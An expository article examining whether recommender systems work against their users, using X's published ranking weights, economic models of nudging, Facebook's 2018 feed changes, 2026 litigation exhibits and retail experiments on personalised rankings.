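# When recommender systems work against their users

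## What it means for a recommender to work against its user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommender systems arrange video home pages, social network timelines, online shop listings and music queues. They exist because catalogues are too large for anyone to look through. A large video site holds millions of clips, of which a phone screen can show only a handful. The company that runs the system (the operator) decides what counts as success. Most operators count what people do next, such as clicking, continuing to watch, replying, buying or coming back the next day. This recorded behaviour is usually called *engagement*.

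Engagement and benefit often go together, as when someone finds a good film and watches it to the end. But a person can also spend an hour on quarrels between strangers and wish afterwards that they had gone to bed. The system records that hour as a success even though the user regrets it. Researchers disagree about how common this is, what causes it and whether better design would prevent it. Much of the disagreement is about the calculation that ranks items in a feed, the scrolling list on which most of these services rely.

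### How ranking works

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest feed to examine because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Twitter's 2023 description of the process, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* on Michael Tsai's blog, has three stages. Software gathers candidate posts from several sources, a machine-learning model ranks them, and filters then remove posts such as those from accounts the user has blocked and those the user has already seen.

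The ranking stage does most of the work. For each candidate post, the model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a list of actions: like it, reply to it, repost it, report it. The operator attaches a weight to every action, positive or negative, and the score of the post is

score = sum over actions of (weight of action × predicted probability of action).

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. A system's *ranking objective* is the quantity it maximises when it orders items, and in a feed like this one the weights express it. The table compares some of the weights from 2023, which are no longer current, with those that X published in August 2026.

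| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | none listed |
| Copying the link to the post | none listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one weight, shared with mute and block) | −43 |
| Mute | −74 (shared) | −59 |
| Block | −74 (shared) | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

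Social Media Today lists the 2023 weights for replies, and *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the ratio of likes to reposts. In that earlier reading, a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the later figure. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a vendor's guide, gives the two negative weights for 2023. For August 2026, Social Media Today relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. All such tables call for some caution, because Michael Tsai's blog quotes a reader of the 2023 code who found weights of 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and only 1 for a reply, which would favour quite different posts.

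Suppose the model is scoring two posts for one user, with probabilities invented for illustration. The first is a holiday photograph from a friend (the two follow each other), with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of a reply that the friend then answers, and a 0.05% chance of a "not interested". The second is a political taunt from a stranger, with a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a reply that the stranger answers, and a 0.4% chance of a "not interested". Under the 2023 weights, the photograph scores 0.05 + 0.135 + 0.075 − 0.037, or 0.223. The taunt scores 0.01 + 0.675 + 0.75 − 0.296, or 1.139, about five times as much. The taunt would rank higher unless its chance of a "not interested" exceeded roughly 1.6%.

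The August 2026 rules reverse the order. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the new code with an AI model's help, describes a bonus that lifts the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, and a multiplier of 0.75 on posts from strangers. The photograph now scores about 0.23 and the taunt about 0.07. Neither the user nor the posts changed between the two calculations. The operator's weights did. (Two toy posts say little about the real feed, where the model makes some sixty predictions per post. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's feed favours posts written to provoke, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.)

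The formula multiplies each weight by a prediction about one viewer, not by a count of likes or reports. People often miss this, and dividing 234 by 0.5 led to the popular but mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for a tiny predicted probability to affect the total. JOPR adds that several adjustments follow the sum. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Of a few thousand candidate posts, 35 reach the screen.

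X's releases have become more informative but are still incomplete. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that the 2023 code lacked the trained model and the data. Early in 2026 X published a newer design, in which a model derived from its Grok chatbot predicts engagement for posts from followed accounts and from a global pool. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that this was a "redacted" version which gave only a pretence of transparency. On 15 May X (2026) added a pipeline that outsiders can run from end to end. The August release also included the ranking code and the signal weights, but X kept private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's unchecked reading of successive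 releases, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in the latest version covered.

### What the score leaves out

No term in these published lists measures whether the user was later glad to have seen the post. Operators cannot observe that directly, so they use a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure in its place. They treat a reply as a sign of interest and a minute of watching as a minute of enjoyment.

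Some proxies are better than others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approved of the 2023 formula for giving a high weight to negative feedback, which lets users teach the system what they don't want, and for apparently ignoring whether a user would pause over a post while scrolling. According to the analysis, optimising for pauses amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. On JOPR's reading, the August 2026 code does include a term for pausing, at 0.004 points per predicted second. That weight is small, since 125 predicted seconds count for as much as a like predicted with certainty.

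Using a proxy also gives people a reason to produce it. If a post is shown to more people when it is predicted to get replies, users have a reason to fish for replies. Mick found that X has begun to label posts that do this and that, according to a note in the code, predicted replies to them no longer count. However, one switch is missing from the public files, and Mick could not confirm that the rule is live.

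### Two utility functions

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) used tools from economics, control theory and game theory to describe any software agent whose reward depends on what a human user does. Recommenders are their running example, but the description also covers some video games and fitness trackers. The agent takes an action, such as showing six videos in a certain layout. The user's response determines the agent's reward and reveals something about the user. The agent then updates its model, and the cycle repeats.

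The agent in this model takes whichever action has the highest expected utility:

expected utility of action *a* = sum over outcomes *s* of P(*s* | *a*, current state) × U(*a*, *s*).

P is the agent's model of the world, here its estimate of how the user will react, and it improves as the agent learns. U is the agent's utility function, which the designer fixes and which gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's standard.

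The ranking score from X has the same form. Showing a post is the action, the predicted probabilities are P, and the weights supply U. (A user can both like a post and reply to it, so the actions are not separate outcomes. The sum still gives the expected utility, provided that the utility of an outcome is the total of the weights of the actions in it.)

Conflict is possible because the user has a utility function too. She opened the app for information, company, or a laugh, and she does better or worse by that standard. She and the recommender cooperate when their utility functions rank the available items the same way, and compete to the degree that the rankings differ. Most real cases mix the two, since a recommender that never pleased anyone would soon lose its users.

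The agent cannot see the user's utility function and has only the user's behaviour to go on. A click is evidence that an item was attractive enough to click, but it doesn't show why. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman observe that the technical literature often treats "maximise relevance to the user" and "maximise the click-through rate" as the same goal. The two goals are the same only as long as clicks are a good proxy for relevance.

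### Four ways to get a click

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman also use the model to classify influence by which part of the user's decision the software acts on. They distinguish coercion, deception, trading and nudging.

Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them. For example, a person who wants a repair guide may have to watch a promotional clip first because she cannot skip it. This is mild coercion, and the boundary of what counts as coercion is unclear. A German antitrust case against Facebook raised the question of whether a network can become so popular that users accept its terms on personal data for fear of isolation, or whether anyone is free to refuse those terms.

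Deception leaves all the user's options open but gives the user a false idea of what one of them is worth. Clickbait is the standard example. The recommender puts an article at the top because people click on its headline, but the article doesn't contain the revelation advertised in the headline. A user who clicks has reasoned well from a false belief about what the article contains.

In trading, the agent gives the user something she values in exchange for something that increases its reward. For example, a news app shows a cyclist an article she wants to read about new bicycle lanes and gets a click in return. The agent models her utility, but serves it only as a means to increase its own reward. This is usually harmless, and most ordinary commerce works the same way. Tension arises when a free video would suit her slightly better but a paid one would earn the operator more.

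Nudging works on the mental shortcuts that people use when they have no time to compare everything. A recommender might place "eleven of your friends shared this" beside an item, or pick the most emotional thumbnail, and so get the user to click on something that suits them less than the items around it. It can do this without misstating anything or changing a price. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman cite online experiments with 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to personality traits drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Those are the best results from advertising, so they indicate an upper limit on the effect, not an average for feeds.

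This classification is hard to apply because trading, nudging and deception can all leave the same log entry, which shows only that the user saw an item and clicked. The entry doesn't record whether she got what she wanted, gave in to a bias or believed a false headline, so a ranker that learns only from clicks cannot separate the three. It may learn its users' weaknesses just as readily as their interests.

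### When software does the nudging

Automated nudges do not necessarily meet the conditions in the original definition of a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). They use "choice architecture" to mean how options are presented, including their order, their wording, and what happens if the person choosing does nothing. A nudge is any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, and it must be cheap and easy to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake is not, because it forbids an option.

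Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Whoever designs the choice is responsible for meeting that condition. A cafeteria manager who moves the fruit to get customers to eat more of it should have reason to think that they would, on reflection, like to do so.

Suppose a video service wants to decide how soon the next episode should start automatically. It tries five seconds, fifteen seconds and no automatic start on three random groups of users, and keeps the version with the most watch time. Every version meets the definition of a nudge, since anyone can press stop and nobody pays more. If five seconds wins, it may be because people enjoy not having to reach for the remote, or because they drift into an episode they had meant to leave for tomorrow. The watch-time figure would be the same in both cases. The winning version may satisfy Thaler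 and Sunstein's condition, but only by luck, because the service didn't test for it. A learning system can run such trials continually, and separately for different sorts of user, without a designer ever looking at the nudges it selects.

Feeds need not stop nudging users. Thaler and Sunstein point out that some choice architecture is unavoidable, and something has to be at the top of the list. Software can also nudge in users' favour, for example by prompting them to think again before sharing an inflammatory story. The objection is to keeping designs because they raise engagement. Under that standard, some designs will push people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the operator's benefit. Critics call such an interface a *dark pattern*.

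### Effects that outlast the click

So far this section has treated the user's beliefs and wants as fixed, but people learn from what they see. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman use the term "second-order effects" for lasting changes in the user that come from long interaction with the software. These effects can occur without anyone planning them, since the agent's reward depends only on the next action.

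A feed can change its user's beliefs because it is a biased sample that is easily mistaken for a fair one. Someone who clicks on articles from one political side gets more of them, may come to think that most people agree, and then clicks on something a little stronger. The system adjusts again, creating a positive feedback loop in which each change enlarges the next. A search engine that answers a question produces the opposite kind of loop, because the person's need shrinks and they leave.

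Rewards can change what a user wants. If an app only occasionally has something delightful in it, checking it may become a habit that the user did not have when she installed it. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman compare pulling down a feed to refresh it with the variable payouts of gambling machines, though in 2018 they judged the evidence on addiction insufficient. This kind of change, called a *preference shift*, is a problem for the whole framework because it alters the utility function used to measure the harm.

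### Two clips

For example, suppose a user opens a video app after work, and two clips are candidates for the top slot. One is a compilation of strangers arguing. The model predicts that she will watch it for 9 minutes, with a 5% chance of a like. The other is a lesson on a guitar piece she has been practising. The model predicts that she will watch it for 4 minutes, with a 20% chance of a like. If a researcher asked her the next morning to rate how much each clip was worth to her from 0 to 10, she would give the arguments 2 and the lesson 8.

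The operator's objective awards 1 point per expected minute and 5 points for a like:

- arguments: 9 + 5 × 0.05 = 9.25
- lesson: 4 + 5 × 0.20 = 5.00

An engagement ranker shows her the arguments. It gains 4.25 points by its own measure over the alternative, and she loses 6 by hers.

The operator could reverse the order by raising the weight of a like above about 33 points, or by predicting the answer she would give the next morning and adding that to the score. A different user, equally unimpressed by the arguments, might happily spend 12 minutes on the lesson. For him the lesson scores 13, and the same software with the same weights picks the clip he prefers on reflection. So the conflict depends on the combination of objective, person and available items. Calling a recommender hostile or friendly makes little sense without asking how often each combination occurs.

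Whether a recommender harmed its user also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose an evening without the app would have been worth 5 to our first user, and searching the catalogue on her own would have got her a clip worth 1. The arguments, at 2, are then worse than the lesson or closing the app but better than searching alone, so two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the recommender harmed her.

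### "Adversarial" as a word about effects

From here on, an interaction is *adversarial* when the system gains from an action that leaves the user worse off by the user's own considered judgement. Both conditions are necessary. If a recommender shows someone a dull film by mistake and she turns it off after a minute, she is worse off but the system has gained nothing, so this is simply an error. The two clips meet the definition when their effect on the user is compared with the lesson's.

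Malice has no part in it. The engineers who set a weight on watch time may sincerely believe that people watch what they enjoy, and the software has no attitude to its users at all. A definition by intent would excuse nearly every case of interest, because a learning system can come upon a profitable weakness without anyone having looked for one. (The term is also unrelated to "adversarial attacks", which are inputs that someone has crafted to make a machine-learning model fail.)

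The weak point of the definition is "considered judgement". Economists infer *revealed preferences* from what people choose, and by that standard the user in the example preferred the arguments. Her *reflective preference* is what she would choose after consideration, and researchers usually measure it by asking people or by letting them commit in advance. The two sometimes diverge, but it's less clear that a user always has a reflective preference. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman note that people decide partly by fast habit and partly by slow deliberation, that a system might end up aligned with either, and that a user may have nothing we could call a real goal. In such cases, there may be no definite answer to whether the recommender worked against her.

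The literature contains three views on whether and why recommenders work against their users. Some hold that the conflict is built in, because an operator that earns money from attention will keep optimizing its software to capture it, regardless of what users would want on reflection. Others hold that recommenders mostly serve their users, who gain far more than they lose from having content sorted for them and can leave if they don't. A third group blames what operators measure, and holds that a feed using better proxies than clicks and time spent could stop working against people even if the same company still ran it.

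## The view that the conflict is built in

The operator in the example of the two clips could have put the guitar lesson on top by changing one weight. People who think the conflict is built in doubt that it would make this change, because doing so would reduce viewing time by five minutes, and the operator earns money from the advertisements shown in that time.

### How exploitation could arise without a plan

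The argument for this view has five steps.

1. Revenue rises with use. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and someone who stays longer sees more advertisements.
2. The operator tests variants of its service on very large numbers of people. Around 2015 Facebook typically changed its ranking two or three times a week, as the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) noted in *‘Hypernudge’*.
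3. The operator keeps the variants that raise use.
4. Some variants raise use by making the service more worthwhile. Others make it harder to stop.
5. As with the next episode that starts automatically, a test records both effects as extra minutes, so the operator collects changes of both sorts without planning to.

How much harm follows depends on the fourth step. Suppose that each variant changes the average user's day by *v* + *w* minutes, where *v* comes from the service being more useful and *w* from its being harder to leave. Suppose also that *v* and *w* are independent and scatter around zero in a bell curve, with standard deviations *s* for *v* and *t* for *w*. Among the variants that raise use, the average share of the gain that comes from *w* is

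share = *t*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

If *s* is 0.2 minutes and *t* is 0.1, the share is a fifth. A company that kept a hundred variants that each added half a minute of daily use would add 50 minutes a day, and people would spend 10 of those minutes because they found it hard to stop. If useful improvements then ran short and *s* fell to 0.1, the share would rise to half.

These numbers are invented, and people disagree about the real ones. Hardly anyone would deny that *t* is above zero. But if *t* is a twentieth of *s*, the share is about a quarter of one per cent, so the problem is trivial even though the argument is still valid. The formula also measures minutes rather than welfare, and users may gain more from the 40 useful minutes than they lose in the other 10.

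Companies answer that exploiting users isn't profitable for long. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in 2026 that profiting from decisions that are bad for people's well-being hurts the company in the long run, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*. A Facebook employee had made a similar point in a training video that Hagey and Horwitz quote: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

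That limits operators, but only for harms that make people leave. A habit that someone regrets but can't break keeps them using the service. A test that runs for a few weeks will also pick up the extra minutes well before it picks up any departures. Competition adds to the pressure, since an operator that holds back may lose users' time to a rival. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* that Mosseri once wrote that his own "stretch goal" for Instagram's short videos was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Instagram's owner Meta (formerly Facebook), told the court that time spent was a way of measuring progress against competitors.

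### Nudges that keep adjusting

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria manager arranges the fruit once, for everybody. Software can tailor a nudge to each person and continually update it, while keeping it largely hidden from its target. Yeung coined the word *hypernudge* for this kind of nudge.

She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, both of which a driver is free to disregard. The hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances, and doesn't change once built. Google Maps suggests a turn and, if the driver ignores it, uses the car's new position and live traffic data to suggest another.

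Three feedback loops keep a hypernudge up to date. The software adjusts a person's options in response to their behaviour. It also sends the data back to the operator, which can store them and use them elsewhere. And it adjusts everyone's options based on trends across the population. In a feed, someone who spends longer reading an argument changes what she sees next, adds to a profile that may help to sell advertisements, and slightly alters what the model predicts for people like her. A single change by Facebook can reach millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump slows one or two cars at a time.

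The mechanism is hard for outsiders to see because it is part of complex models that companies usually protect as trade secrets. Yeung reports that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300. The user had no way to compare those 300 with the other 1,200.

Disclosure may not help much. Yeung cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person accepts would take 244 hours a year, and she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's view that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". In one experiment, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions in other people's posts affected what they wrote. Facebook claimed that these users had consented by accepting its terms of service, and defended the work as an attempt to make its content more relevant and engaging. Its chief technology officer later acknowledged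 that the company had mishandled the study.

Yeung's concept explains how software could exploit each person's weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that any particular system does. Hypernudges can also serve users' goals. Google Maps is one, and most drivers want to arrive sooner. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but her paper is conceptual and she doesn't measure their effect on anyone. She also concedes that liberal political theory offers few grounds for objecting to designs that keep people logged in, so long as the company discloses them and users agree. She replies that such technologies shape the people who are supposed to be agreeing, but this is a claim about preference shift and needs its own evidence.

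### Unpredictable rewards

Critics who say that feeds exploit weak self-control often point to the pull of unpredictable rewards. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave animals food for pressing a lever. When the number of presses needed varied unpredictably, the animals pressed quickly and kept pressing long after the food had stopped. Slot machines pay out in this way. A feed works in roughly the same way, because most swipes bring up little of interest and an occasional one brings up something the user really likes.

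The psychiatrist Sally Satel (2026), in *Can You Really Be Addicted to Social Media*, finds it unsurprising that designers would try to capitalise on this. She is more sceptical of the usual talk of dopamine, which a psychologist she quotes calls the "Kim Kardashian of neurotransmitters". Internal TikTok documents also draw the comparison with gambling, describing a "slot machine effect" and a loss of user agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

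The comparison with a slot machine fits the experience of scrolling well. Another try takes almost no effort, its result is unpredictable, and neither the machine nor an endless feed has a natural stopping point. But a slot machine draws its results at random and pays back less than it takes in, so regular players can expect to lose. A feed has no fixed house edge. It takes up users' time, but they may find that time well spent.

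A ranker doesn't ordinarily deal at random either. It tries to put its best prediction first, and the dull stretches occur because its predictions are often wrong and because friends don't post good things on a timetable. To imitate a slot machine deliberately, an operator would have to hold good items back, or let the software learn to, and that would need separate evidence. (A letterbox also pays out irregularly, and nobody loses an evening to one. The unpredictability probably matters only when there is an endless supply and the next try is instant.)

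The medical comparison is weaker still. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and Mosseri testified that he disagrees that people can be clinically addicted to these platforms. But this doesn't settle whether recommender systems work against their users, since a person without any disorder can still spend an evening on a platform when she would rather have done something else.

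### What Facebook learned from its 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He said research suggested that passive watching was worse for people than interacting with one another, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz, who reviewed internal memos for the *Wall Street Journal*, found that Facebook also had a less public motive, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

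Facebook measured the success of the new ranking in points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The score was then multiplied by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that multiplication, a quarrel with 20 substantial comments counted as much as 600 likes.

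Before setting these values, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful and learned that who was interacting mattered more to them than how, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that reaction emojis got five times the value of a like because staff took them to signal a greater emotional impression. But that impression could be a bad one, and a comment earned the same points whether it was kind or furious.

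In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Yet when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians had begun to write for the new formula. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the formula. Facebook's data scientists concluded that weighting reshared material heavily amplified angry voices.

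One remedy removed the boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. In early tests on civic and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. After the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

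Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, answered that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

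Stepanov's memo is the best evidence for the built-in view, because it records a change that staff thought would improve the feed and a limit that engagement placed on it, but it is one manager's account of one meeting. The other memos show that staff believed the formula rewarded anger, and that publishers and parties had told them so. Both groups had an interest in blaming the formula, since the publishers had lost traffic and the parties had their own tone to excuse. None of the memos measures how much worse off an ordinary user was. Facebook also accepted less time on its site, which a company set on maximising that time would not have done, though it was trying to keep people coming back.

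The later history of the emojis fits the view less well. By September 2020 a reaction counted for between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. When Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero, engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of *Washington Post* reporting. (Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the *Post*'s headline about "five points for anger" because every reaction had received five points.) If the weight on anger was earning Facebook nothing, it looks more like a mistake in measurement than a way of making money.

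### What the jury saw in 2026

Lawsuits have since brought out many more documents. In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. The jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded her $6 million in total (Fortune, 2026). YouTube has appealed (Huamani, 2026).

The most solid exhibits are about the time users spend. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Duffy and colleagues report that a 2022 list of "milestones" projected that average time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had given up time goals in favour of "utility and value", that milestones were expectations, not goals, and that people use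 things more when they find them valuable. YouTube had aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Its vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, told the jury that the site "is not designed to maximize time" and that the aim was to give people value, according to Dawn's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*.

So both companies wanted more of people's time and tracked it, at least in those years. This doesn't explain why people stayed, because a company whose product was simply getting better could have set the same targets.

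The most quoted exhibit is an internal chat at Meta, which K.G.M.'s lawyer described in his opening statement, according to DRG News (2026). The Markup (2026) quotes a researcher as writing that "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* attributes the second remark to another employee and quotes it as beginning "LOL, I mean, all social media". The exchange shows that people who worked on Instagram talked about it in these terms, perhaps half in jest, but it isn't a finding about users. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life and that she had turned to its app to cope.

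A less famous message from a Meta researcher may matter more. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against the technology companies, the researcher wrote of being told, for "policy/legal reasons", to delete the answers to a survey question about how bad something had made people feel. An operator that deletes such answers cannot use them to rank content. But this is one person's report, and who gave the instruction and how widely it applied are unclear. Mosseri said he did not know who the researcher was.

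Other exhibits concern children, whose self-control is weaker. In a 2020 Meta document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, according to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’*. Zuckerberg told the jury that Meta bars children under 13 and that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue. If the revenue figure is correct, Meta has a smaller immediate incentive to pursue teenagers, but parents and campaigners reply that it wants young users because they will later be adult users.

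The Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026) collects YouTube documents from a related federal case. In 2019 company strategists stated the conflict plainly, writing that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their efforts on digital wellbeing. In a 2021 document a product manager explained that helping late-night viewers fall asleep offered a lower return than other projects. According to a 2018 presentation, about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, watched for more than two hours a day. That figure is the closest any of these exhibits comes to showing how common the conflict is, but it measures heavy viewing, and some of those people may have been happy with all the time they spent.

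The group's commentary goes further than the papers. It describes the 32 million as minors, though the age range runs to 24. It treats a correlation between late viewing and emotional problems as if the viewing caused the problems. It also presents "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction" as YouTube's real aim, though it comes from an employee's 2012 notes on a creator app. Google's lawyer was selective too, telling the jury that K.G.M. had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over the previous five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). That period leaves out the childhood years in which she says the habit began.

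More documents became public in August, when 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland. One was a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The states alleged that Meta had built its recommendation algorithms to maximise young people's engagement while telling the public that the algorithms were for users' benefit. Meta called the claims unsubstantiated and said the states had no proof that anyone had been misled, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Federal trial over allegedly addictive Facebook, Instagram features begins*. Meta later settled.

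Lawyers picked all of these exhibits to win cases, and the filing behind the "pushers" chat alone ran to 5,807 pages. The exhibits show that some employees saw a conflict and that managers sometimes put use first. They don't show how often managers did so, because nobody has counted the decisions that favored users.

### What the view predicts

All three views are consistent with a company sometimes showing people things they regret. They differ on what the company will do once it knows. If the conflict is built in, operators will adopt changes that help users only if they don't reduce use, and will refuse or reverse the rest even after their own staff have measured the benefit. Those who blame measurement expect a better measure to improve the ranking without a change of owner.

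On this view, how a service makes money should also matter. A service that charges a flat subscription gains little from an extra hour of use, except that the customer may be more likely to renew, so it should exploit weak self-control less than one that sells advertisements. If the problem is instead what operators measure, two services that rank by watch time should fail in the same way, whether users or advertisers pay.

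A third test is what happens to users as prediction improves. More accurate models of people should find their weaknesses faster, so if the conflict is built in, users with poor self-control will do worse as the models improve. Someone who thinks that recommenders mostly serve their users would expect the same improvement to leave people better off. The built-in view would be hard to defend if an advertising-funded operator kept a change for years knowing that it reduced use and revenue, when no court or regulator required it to.

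## The view that recommenders mostly serve their users

People who think that recommenders mostly serve their users don't expect operators to make many sacrifices of that kind, because they think an operator's interests rarely conflict with its users'. When someone opens an app after work and finds something good to watch, both the viewer and the company that sold an advertisement beside it benefit. On this view, most recommendations work this way, the clip of strangers arguing is an exception, and the operator has its own reasons to make such exceptions rarer.

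The argument starts from the cost of looking. A person with half an hour free could easily spend ten minutes of it searching and still miss the clip she would have liked best. A recommender does most of that searching for her, and in return the operator gets her attention and some data about her. She can end the arrangement by closing the app. An operator that wants her back next year therefore has to keep her reasonably happy, whatever it might gain from her tonight. (Defenders add that some audits, which test a recommender from outside, have found users seeking out harmful content for themselves.)

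An operator that declines to rank is still a choice architect, since some choice architecture is unavoidable, as Thaler and Sunstein point out. Showing the newest posts first, for example, favours people who post often. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, and the share of "untrustworthy" material in their feeds rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects these results in its account of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several of the platforms also said that people on such feeds came back less often, and that the gap lasted for months or years.

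The return visits support the fair-trade argument better than the minutes do, because people would also spend fewer minutes on a feed that was easier to stop using. Opening the app is a new decision each time, although people also do it out of habit. The figures on untrustworthy material don't support ranking by engagement alone, because the ranked feeds used measures of quality as well as predictions of clicks and replies.

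### What shoppers gain from a personalised list

Online shops provide firmer evidence, because buyers weigh each item against its price. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what she pays for it. Economists can estimate it from what people look at, pass over and buy.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, analyses a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Some customers saw products ranked for them individually, while others all saw the same list of bestsellers. Personalisation led customers to search and buy more. Because higher sales could simply mean that the retailer had got better at selling, Donnelly and colleagues estimated a model of how customers search and used it to infer the retailer's objective from its rankings. They found that the retailer gave some weight to profit, but that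 consumer surplus still rose substantially.

The customers looked further than before, presumably because the list contained more worth looking at. This differs a little from the usual claim that recommenders save time. The gains were also uneven, as Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. People with ordinary tastes would probably gain least, because a bestseller list already suits them.

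In a separate experiment, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, followed 9 million customers of the furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber works, from January 2020 to December 2021. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought than customers who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns are a useful measure because a customer can use a chair for a week before deciding whether to keep it, which makes the decision more considered than a click.

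Korganbekova and Zuber then simulated what would happen if a browser deleted each customer's history after seven days of inactivity. The accuracy of the retailer's predictions fell by nearly half, and consumer welfare fell by 19%, from about $25 to $20. Customers who respond strongly to prices and find searching burdensome lost the most, because with a worse list they gave up sooner or bought something that suited them less. Their losses are only weak evidence that personalisation doesn't mainly exploit the customers least able to search for themselves, since the simulation infers welfare from customers' choices and could hardly have detected exploitation.

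Retailers and customers may not share the gains equally. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports a field experiment at another retailer. Each recommended product page that customers viewed replaced 0.14 keyword search pages and 0.63 category pages. The recommendations generated a surplus worth 3.8% of sales, with two-thirds going to the retailer as additional revenue and the rest to customers as price savings.

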